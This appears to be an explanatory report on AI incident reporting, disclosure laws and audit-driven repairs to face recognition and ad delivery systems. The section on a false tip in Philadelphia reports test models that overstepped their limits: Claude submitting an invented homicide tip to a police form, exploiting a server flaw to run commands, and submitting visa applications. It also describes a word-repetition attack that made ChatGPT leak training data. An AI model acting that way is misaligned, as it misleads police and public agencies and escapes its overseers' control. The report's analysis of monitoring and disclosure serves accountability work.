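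This repair addresses the cause and includes a search for earlier victims, but it took more than four years, several lawyers and a second well-known arrest in the same city. It is also hard for outsiders to verify, because people whom police wrongly arrest in the future may never learn that a face search was involved.

### Why counts mislead

The number of reports about a system depends on four quantities:

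reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone notices × share of those that someone reports.

An auditor usually wants to know how often a system causes harm when it is used, but an incident database contains only the harms that people report. Suppose two cities use the same software to decide 100,000 benefit claims each, and it wrongly rejects 1,000 people in each city. The first city explains in its letters that software made the decision, so 40% of those people realise what happened, and a tenth of them report it. The second city sends refusals with no explanation, so only 5% realise, and a tenth of those report it. The first city will have 40 reports and the second will have 5, so the software will look eight times as harmful in the city that disclosed its use.

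Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret, because the counts depend on how much people use AI and how much journalists report on it. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If use of AI had tripled in that time, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. The count could also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI, without any change in the amount or rate of harm.

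*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor find their incidents in news articles, so most listed incidents first had to interest a journalist. A journalist would cover an arrest in front of two children, but probably not 20,000 people each losing €3 a month.

The choice of sources can also determine which kind of harm seems most common. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) studied 6,639 classified incidents: 6,297 security problems and 342 harms such as discrimination or deepfakes. The 95% share for security can't be generalized to all AI incidents, because software engineers have reported security holes to public databases for decades, while rejected job applicants have no similar habit or place to report.

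*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that people underreport AI harms so widely that even a database that counts some events twice probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That seems right for totals, but it doesn't justify comparing companies or years, because the share of harms that goes unreported may differ between them.

### How the databases build their records

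The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. If ten newspapers describe the arrest of Robert Williams, the database should contain ten reports and one incident. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the database also records variants, which are events whose causes, harms and type of system resemble those of an earlier incident. Editors have to decide which incident each new report belongs to, and the paper proposes software that suggests likely matches.

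The OECD's monitor is more automated. It groups news articles by event and uses language models to sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. It can therefore cover far more articles than human editors could, but it sometimes records a general story about a trend as a single event. AIAAIC, a third collection, relies on human editors and includes controversies as well as incidents. All three would probably list the Williams case, but their totals cannot be compared or added.

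*Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026) merged records from the three collections and removed duplicates, which left 1,901 incidents. Its coders recorded the type of risk, who suffered the harm, and which organisations provided or deployed the system. It dated each incident by when the harm began, if recorded, and otherwise by the date in the database. A chart of incidents by year therefore partly reflects when people entered the records.

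The study measured how consistently its two coders worked with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, κ is 0.8. In the study's three runs, κ was 0.86–0.92 for the provider but only 0.66–0.84 for the deployer. News stories may often name the company that made a system but include less about who used it. Auditors should be careful with the deployer data, since in cases like Detroit's the deployer caused much of the harm.

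Other studies found less agreement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis* applied its categories to 46 incidents collected by another group and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a language model labelled how organisations had responded to 300 incidents, choosing up to five labels each. The study scored agreement between two annotators by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels they used between them. If one chose "apology" and "refund" and the other chose "refund" and "suspension", the score would be 1/3. The model scored 0.76 with one person and 0.81 with the other, and the two people agreed with each other less than either did with the model. The model's labels exactly matched one person's in 48% of cases and the other's in 55%. The figure in a claim such as "companies withdrew the system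 after a fifth of incidents" could therefore change noticeably with a different annotator.

To make reports more uniform, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, covering the harm, the people affected and the system, among other things. It lets countries add their own rules. A common form would make records easier to merge, but would not help more people notice when software has harmed them.

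Individual incident records are more useful to auditors than the totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes recording how each failure of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) happened and turning the records into test scenarios. The same approach could work for ordinary services. Based on the Williams case, for example, an auditor could give detectives a wrong match and check whether anyone looks for other evidence before the line-up.

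### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. As Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts, Claude filled in the site's tip form as though it might have information about a real case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

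Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date the company told the police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said their safeguards had limited the effect, but that this did not make it less serious for a system to present invented information as a person's knowledge of a killing.

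If CBS News is right about the date, 81 days passed between the tip and the warning. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the last nine days, because such deadlines normally start when a company learns of an event. To shorten the first 72 days, Anthropic would have had to check what its model was doing on real websites much sooner.

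Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other cases, including one in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each government agency involved. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. The review first covered cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later widened it to other tests in which Claude could reach the internet.

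Rijo also notes that the report omits how many transcripts Anthropic reviewed, how many incidents it found and in what share of runs they occurred. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such behaviour is rare. Unlike the press, Anthropic has the logs and could publish these figures.

As a repair, the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. The software blocked every case in the report. Retesting on those cases is a sensible first check, but a stronger test would use cases that the developers had not seen when they built the software.

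The tip is also hard to classify under the definitions. It did not mislead an investigation, so under the OECD's terms it was arguably a hazard. But a police force that has to sort real tips from invented ones might reasonably count the false record itself as harm.

The disclosures also prompted a federal response. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, linked a new demand for reports from AI companies to Anthropic's incidents involving government systems. In one of these, a test model submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A White House task force now wants companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately, and its plans include a reporting system. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence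 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report.

### Who has a legal duty to report

Three laws impose deadlines on AI companies in particular.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk system | The developer of a frontier model | A large developer of frontier models |
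| What | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm, some thefts or losses of control that injure people, or dangerous deception of the developer by a model | Similar critical safety incidents |
| To whom | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
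| Normal deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |

Article 73 could cover a discriminatory hiring or benefits system, because the Act treats many such systems as high-risk and anti-discrimination law protects a fundamental right. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes guidance that the Commission issued for consultation in September 2025. The draft would limit reports about rights to serious, large-scale interference, and it gives the example of a recruitment system that discriminates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission still listed this guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus two months later.

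In practice, a vendor of hiring software probably has no enforceable duty under Article 73 before December 2027. Article 73 is in a chapter that was due to apply from August 2026. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III are postponed for systems such as hiring tools. Those sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and the duty of a deployer to tell the provider about a serious incident.

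After that, where a report goes may depend on who built the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and receive some serious-incident reports itself. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

The two American laws would not cover a discriminatory hiring or benefits system. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The pymetrics models and Amsterdam's Smart Check took far less. Even if the retail chain's screener ran on a frontier model, unfairly rejecting women would not be reportable. Apart from some cases of deception, an event must involve death, physical injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than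 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar scope. The false tip in Philadelphia would not have been reportable under either law.

Even Article 73 has a large gap. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a biased score that nobody notices never has to be reported. An audit with results for each group is one of the few ways to discover such bias, but the resulting duty to report could give a cautious company a reason not to commission one. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring audits as well as incident reports.

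### Lessons from aviation and medical devices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including its purpose, who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. Aviation and medicine have made these choices differently.

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

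The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

When reports are confidential, people disclose near misses they would otherwise hide. Confidentiality might also have helped the welfare clerk, who may not have wanted to tell a manager that the new software was unreliable. But the reports do not produce reliable counts, and *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that NASA itself warns against using them to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. Anonymity also makes it difficult to compensate a particular victim.

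For medical devices, US law relies more on a duty to report. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would probably cause serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. Article 73 has no such rule, so it would not require a provider to report the mistake that the clerk caught.

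A duty to report incidents works only if it falls on people who see the harm. A 1986 study by the US government's auditors found that manufacturers' reports covered less than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and in 1990 Congress extended the duty to hospitals. An equivalent rule for AI would require employers and welfare offices to report, as well as vendors. Even with a wider duty, a device that is slightly less accurate for a whole group of patients may go unreported because no single event stands out. The pulse oximeters that worked less well on Black patients had this fault.

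The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious air accidents. It is independent of the regulator and cannot fine anyone, but it can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings on the cause. No equivalent body investigates AI incidents. In Detroit, Williams's lawyers had to sue to get the police records, which few victims can do. Without an investigator, a report may only establish that something went wrong, as with the IRS chats that ended for unknown reasons.

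*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) favours combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. That makes sense because the three routes reach people who know different things. A vendor has the logs, a clerk has seen the mistake, and a claimant knows what happened afterwards. But a citizen's report helps only if somebody handles it properly, and New York's hotline lost most of the test complaints about hiring tools.

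### Coordinated disclosure of flaws

When security researchers find a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, they usually tell the company privately how to reproduce it. The company confirms and fixes the flaw, and the researchers publish the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. The delay gives users time to install the repair before criminals learn about the flaw.

Reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it can also work for AI. In 2023, researchers found that when they told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it sometimes printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. Publishing immediately would have helped others extract more personal information.

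Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose a wider reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. People who find flaws would report them on a standard form, and developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, with legal protection for people acting in good faith. A central body would pass each report to every affected company, which is useful because the same trick often works on models from several developers.

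The disclosure process used for security flaws works less well for flaws that harm particular groups. A single rejected Black applicant does not prove discrimination in the way that a single break-in proves a security hole. Reporters may need hundreds of paired applications as evidence, and the company can still dispute which standard applies. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore suggest that an independent panel settle disputes between developers and the people who find flaws. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Buolamwini founded, has also published a report on adapting bug bounties to algorithmic harms.

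Secrecy is also harder to justify. If a screener rejects qualified women, announcing the problem early gives criminals nothing to exploit, and more women may lose interviews each week it stays secret. A short delay could still be reasonable to let the company check the result, but the finder should probably publish much sooner than 90 days unless the employer stops using the score.

In one trial in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants won money if they showed that the model's public documentation needed to change, for example because it described the model's abilities or dangers wrongly (McGregor et al., *To Err is AI*, 2024). A panel from the model's own safety programme judged the entries. Requiring participants to compare the model's behaviour with its documentation avoided many arguments about what counted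 as a flaw. The developers could repair some problems just by correcting the documentation, although that would help only people who read it.

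## What companies repaired after audits were published

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis services from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the company behind Face++. None of these companies had asked to be audited, unlike the developers of OLMo, who had invited outsiders to look for flaws. All three companies still released more accurate versions within about six months of receiving the results, and people often cite this as proof that publishing an audit leads to repairs.

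### The retest of August 2018

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a draft of the paper that named none of them. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. The delay gave the companies time to respond before the public knew, as in the disclosure of security flaws. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

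In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same portraits of parliamentarians. They added two companies that the first audit had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to the first audit.

| Share misclassified | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
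|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50% | 6.60% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | 8.66% |

The error rate for darker women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. IBM halved its rate, and Microsoft cut its rate by 93%. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing overall accuracy. All five services still did worst on darker women. The figures leave out any face that a service failed to detect, so a service that missed many dark faces could still score well.

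IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, and suggested that the improvements came from more varied training data. Microsoft also set up an internal ethics committee, and IBM published a set of principles. Megvii seems to have said the least, although the researchers looked only at English-language sources.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the result in January 2019. It argued that gender classification and face recognition are different technologies, that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that police should use a confidence threshold of 99%. It also said its own tests of the current version found no significant difference in gender classification between ethnic groups.

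The first objection is correct, and NIST later confirmed it in general terms, but Amazon also sold gender classification, which the researchers had tested. The second objection was fair by January 2019, since Amazon had updated the service in November, but customers in August had used the version that failed.

A confidence threshold lowers the reported error rate by excluding uncertain answers. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own copy of the test, against the auditors' 16.97%, because it counted only answers with more than 99% confidence. Such a figure is hard to interpret unless the company also reports the share of faces it left out. Amazon did not require customers to use the 99% setting, and an Oregon sheriff's office that used its software told reporters it set no threshold at all. Dozens of AI researchers defended the study in an open letter that spring and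 asked Amazon to stop selling the software to police.

### Whether publicity caused the repairs

Publicity caused the repairs only if the services really improved, they were not about to improve anyway, and the companies responded to the publicity rather than just to the information in the audits.

The services improved on this test. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but the paper explained how to collect them, and IBM had built its own version of the set. A company could therefore have tuned its software to official portraits without improving it much for other pictures.

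It is much harder to know what would have happened without the audit. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they can't serve as a comparison group. If Amazon's error rate for darker women had fallen from 50% to 31% over the same period, it would have improved as much as Microsoft's did, without any publicity. The researchers also picked the first three companies partly for their market share rather than at random, and large companies may update their products more often than small ones.

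The improvement was greatest for darker women, who had the most errors to remove, while lighter men had almost none. The companies may have been responding to the audit's main finding, but any general improvement could have produced the same pattern.

The dates also make it uncertain whether publicity prompted the repairs. IBM took 66 days, and 52 of them had passed before the first newspaper article appeared. IBM may already have been working on an update, or it may have hurried because it knew that publication was coming. Microsoft and Megvii released their versions one day apart, too close for either to have copied the other's repair.

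IBM and Microsoft both cited the audit, so it probably influenced what they worked on and perhaps when they released it. Nobody can tell from these data how much of the improvement the audit caused, or whether a private letter would have worked as well.

Even if the named companies had been chosen at random, five companies would have been too few to establish whether naming them reduced their error rates. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so the three named companies would have had the three lowest error rates by chance 1 time in 10. With eight companies, four of them named, the chance would be 1 in 70.

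A stronger study would test perhaps 20 vendors several times before telling anyone, to see how quickly they were already improving. The researchers would then send every vendor its results privately and randomly choose half to name in public immediately. They would name the others six months later, after a retest, so that customers would not stay uninformed for long. The retest would use both old and new photographs, because a vendor that had tuned its software to the old ones would do much better on them than on the new ones.

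### Tasks that the first audit did not name

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues came close to one part of that design by testing different tasks on different photographs. In October 2019 they tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups in *Gender Shades*. No earlier public audit had included Clarifai. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups on which each service was most and least accurate.

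| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age, to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's service got the gender wrong in one of 1,600 pictures, and Amazon's in four. This is some evidence that neither company had merely tuned its software to parliamentary portraits, and supports Amazon's claim to have improved. However, celebrities are an easy test. Microsoft's service could name the person in almost 99% of the pictures, so it had probably been trained on other photographs of the same people.

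The two companies that earlier audits had named for gender classification had tiny gaps on that task but gaps of about 29 points on age, where darker women fared worst. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may repair only the tasks on which auditors publicly test them. That is plausible, but the age result supports it only weakly. Nobody had measured the age gap before, so it may have shrunk too. The celebrities' ages also differed, averaging 32 for lighter women and 37 for darker women. Each group contained only 20 people, so if a service tended to get all of one person's pictures right or all of them wrong, the margin of error could be 25 to 30 points, about as large as the gap.

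Clarifai's smaller gap on age is no credit to it, because it was right only 55% of the time overall.

Repairing a product can also encourage people to use it, even when some people think it should not be sold at all. A gender classifier that made no errors on men and women would still have no correct answer for many non-binary people. Uber's face checks locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts, and lower error rates on the *Gender Shades* test would not have helped them.

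### What audits cost the people in the pictures

Testing a service on more darker-skinned women requires collecting more photographs of them. *Saving Face* used pictures of celebrities who had not agreed to take part, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Letting people opt out would help only those who knew they were included, and removing their pictures would make later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

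Balancing a test set also exposes some groups more than others. The researchers took 800 pictures of Black celebrities from a collection that had about 30,000, and 800 of white celebrities from about 339,000. By these counts, a picture of a Black celebrity was about 11 times as likely to be chosen, although the paper gives the figure as only two times.

Companies that repair their software with more varied data face the same problem of consent on a larger scale. After *Gender Shades*, IBM tried to reduce its errors for one group of people by building Diversity in Faces, a data set of about a million photographs from Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to help train face recognition. A startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces.

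An auditor can reduce this problem by paying volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did for its tests of police software, and by keeping the pictures private. Keeping them private also makes it harder for a company to train its system on the test pictures.

### Four kinds of repair

Repairs differ in what they change, and each kind leaves a different problem behind.

| What changes | Example | What can remain |
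|---|---|---|
| Data or model | The 2018 face-analysis updates, or the health score's new target | A task that harms people even when the software works |
| Threshold | The stricter setting for British police searches | The model's unequal scores |
| Permitted use | Amazon's ban on police use of its face recognition | The same software for other customers |
| Availability | IBM's withdrawal from face recognition | Earlier sales, and rival products |

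Changing a threshold is the quickest of these repairs to make and to reverse. British police chiefs dropped their stricter threshold after about a month.

Restrictions on use also last only as long as the company chooses to keep them. In June 2020, during protests against racism in US policing, Amazon imposed a one-year ban on police use of its face recognition, and later extended it indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. The protests and the audits probably both contributed to these decisions, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more, since *Gender Shades* was by then more than two years old.

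IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019 and announced in June 2020 that it was leaving the market for general-purpose face recognition. Three years later, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract of nearly $70 million for a British government biometrics platform that would include face matching. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose face recognition. Whether the contract counts as a reversal depends on how one reads the promise IBM wrote.

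Some companies withdrew the task that *Gender Shades* had tested. Google stopped labelling people as men or women in its image-analysis service in February 2020, because appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces. For ordinary customers, retiring them ended the 29-point gap in age estimates, which four years of better training data had not been shown to do. Twitter made the same kind of repair when it stopped cropping photographs.

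Withdrawing open access to a product can also make it harder to examine. After the 2018 retest, Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall, so outsiders had to pay more to test it, while business customers could still use it.

Other repairs may shift harm to different groups, as perhaps happened to women and Dutch applicants when Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model. Auditors therefore have to retest every group after a repair, including those that had no problem before.

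### The order against Rite Aid

A regulator can require several kinds of repair at once. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of US stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the system produced thousands of false matches. It flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches afterwards.

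The proposed settlement of December 2023 banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, so that it could not keep benefiting from data it should not have collected. If Rite Aid later used a similar system, it would have to tell customers when it acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. Those duties would have addressed one of the worst features of the original system, that Rite Aid had discouraged employees from revealing it.

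The order repaired little that was still in use. Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reports that Rite Aid denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier. When Reuters published an investigation of the cameras in July 2020, the company had already told Reuters that they were off. Rite Aid therefore withdrew the system around the time of the Reuters investigation, years before the regulator's order.

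The settlement carried no fine. A Commission spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. The ban was still in force in October 2025, by which time Rite Aid had closed all its stores, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025). The order does not bind other retailers, but its main value is probably as a warning to them.

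### Facebook's housing advertisements

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by race. In March 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights groups and removed many targeting options for housing, job and credit advertisements. This repair had a measurable target, and independent researchers have tested it.

That repair changed what advertisers could choose but not how Facebook delivered their advertisements. The next month, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published experiments in which they bought job advertisements with the same budget and target audience. Facebook showed those for lumber work to an audience about 90% male and those for supermarket cashiers to one about 85% female, though the researchers had asked for neither imbalance. The experiments supported the US housing department's case against the company but did not prompt it, because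 the department had filed its charge, which covered both targeting and delivery, days earlier.

#### How delivery becomes unequal

Advertisements compete in an auction each time Facebook has a space to fill. The winner is the one with the highest total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of $1 and, for simplicity, a quality score of zero. If the model predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click, the advertisement is worth 0.020 for a woman and 0.010 for a man. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.015 for both, only women will be shown the flat, so a modest difference in predicted interest excludes all men from seeing it.

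The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta, Facebook's owner, to build a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the people who are seeing it with those who could have seen it, and raises or lowers the bid to make the two groups more similar. For example, if an advertisement's value in the auction for men were 0.01, multiplying the bid by 1.6 would raise that value to 0.016, which could be enough to beat a rival advertisement.

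The measure of success is

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible views − share of actual views|.

If men account for half of the eligible views but 40% of the actual ones, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men for the two distributions to match. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

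Meta denied liability and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law at the time, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also had to drop Special Ad Audience, a tool from the 2019 settlement that was meant to find similar users without bias. Researchers had tested the tool and found that the bias persisted.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets for Meta to meet by the end of that year. The variance by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the variance by estimated race had to be at most 10% for 81.0%. Meta (2023) described the system as the result of more than a year of work with the government. The company also chose to apply it to job and credit advertisements.

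#### What independent tests found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first independent test of the system. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance by sex was already below 5% for most advertisements without the system.

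The researchers could not see Meta's official baseline, so they used the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on. That choice almost guarantees that the system will look accurate. Still, advertisements with very different natural audiences ended up with similar ones, which is good evidence of a real effect.

With the system on, however, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. Suppose 600 women and 400 men would have seen it without the system, and 380 of each see it with the system. This closes the gap through what philosophers call levelling down, since 20 fewer men see the advertisement even though the repair was supposed to help them.

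The targets allow it because they count views rather than people. An advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues used political advertisements as a stand-in and calculated that Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving out 79% of all views if it exempted the largest campaigns, though nobody has shown that Meta does this.

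Meta's repair seems to have been weaker for job and credit advertisements, where no court required it. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55–60%, much closer to the 60–65% without the system. They tested only one advertisement, repeated with three audiences. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of traits. It also left out education advertisements, although an earlier audit had found racial bias in the delivery of university advertisements.

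Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Ordinary advertisers seldom know their audience's race, so they could not easily use this method themselves, but Meta could do it for them. The result is strong evidence that the extra cost came from Meta's design and that fairness did not require it.

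Guidehouse, the official reviewer and a consulting firm that Meta pays, could not have discovered most of this. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied and received no information about cost. It also had to create synthetic data to supplement its analysis because detailed records were not available.

#### Whether the repair is still running

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper from the month before, describes the system as still operating and also covering age, which the settlement did not require. It is unclear whether Meta has kept it on since. Meta still had a page on special advertising categories in September, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, but Meta could keep the categories and switch off the system behind them. Researchers could find out by repeating the paired test, whose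 72 advertisements had a combined budget of $1,440.
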